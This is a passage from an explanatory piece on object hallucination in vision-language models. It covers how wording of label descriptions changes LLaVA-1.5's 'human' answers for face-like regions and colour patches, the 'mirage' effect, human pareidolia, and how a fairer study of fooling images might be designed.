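Removing the list of labels does not guarantee a better answer. Chen and colleagues asked models to describe 20 patches of plain colour in a few words, and Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20. One description was "a person standing in a room with a white wall".

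The wording of a question can also strongly affect a model's answers, even when the possible answers stay the same. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" when Chen and colleagues changed their descriptions of the five categories. The face-like regions are parts of objects in which people had seen a non-human face.

| Description of the categories | Face-like regions called human | Plain colour patches called human |
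|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11% | 12% |
| Most categories described as kinds of face | 59% | 0% |
| As above, with a hint that the picture may contain a face-like pattern | 96% | 100% |

With the middle wording, the answers depended on the picture, but with the other two there was no sign that the face made "human" more likely. A researcher who used only one wording could therefore have reached a very different conclusion about whether the model detected faces, depending on which one they chose. A third model, SmolVLM, labelled nearly nine in ten of the face-like regions "other" and almost every real face "human", so some models can avoid mistaking a face-like region for a person.

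All three are small models, and larger recent ones may do better. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) reports a similar mixture with older models. When shown random noise, these models mostly answered "no" to simple questions about whether an object was present, but they did much worse on harder questions. Answering "no" is also easier than naming an object, because the question supplies the object to reject.

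*Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the "mirage" effect, in which vision-language models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image they haven't been given. The same process may operate when there is an image, so a model that labels a fooling image correctly might be relying on the question, or on which objects people usually ask about.

People are also suggestible. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* cites experiments in which people led to expect faces or letters reported them in about a third of pure-noise images. A fair test of whether models abstain would need to give people and models the same hints and count how often each reports an object in a picture that has none.

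A study of fooling images would also need new ones, because the pictures from 2015 have been online with their labels for more than a decade, and a model may have learned which label goes with each. The researchers could evolve new images, ask people and models "What is this?" with "nothing" as an acceptable answer, and include scrambled and plain-colour versions as controls. If a model answered "bagel" for both the blob and a flat patch of the same orange-yellow, the blob's shape would have had little to do with its answer.
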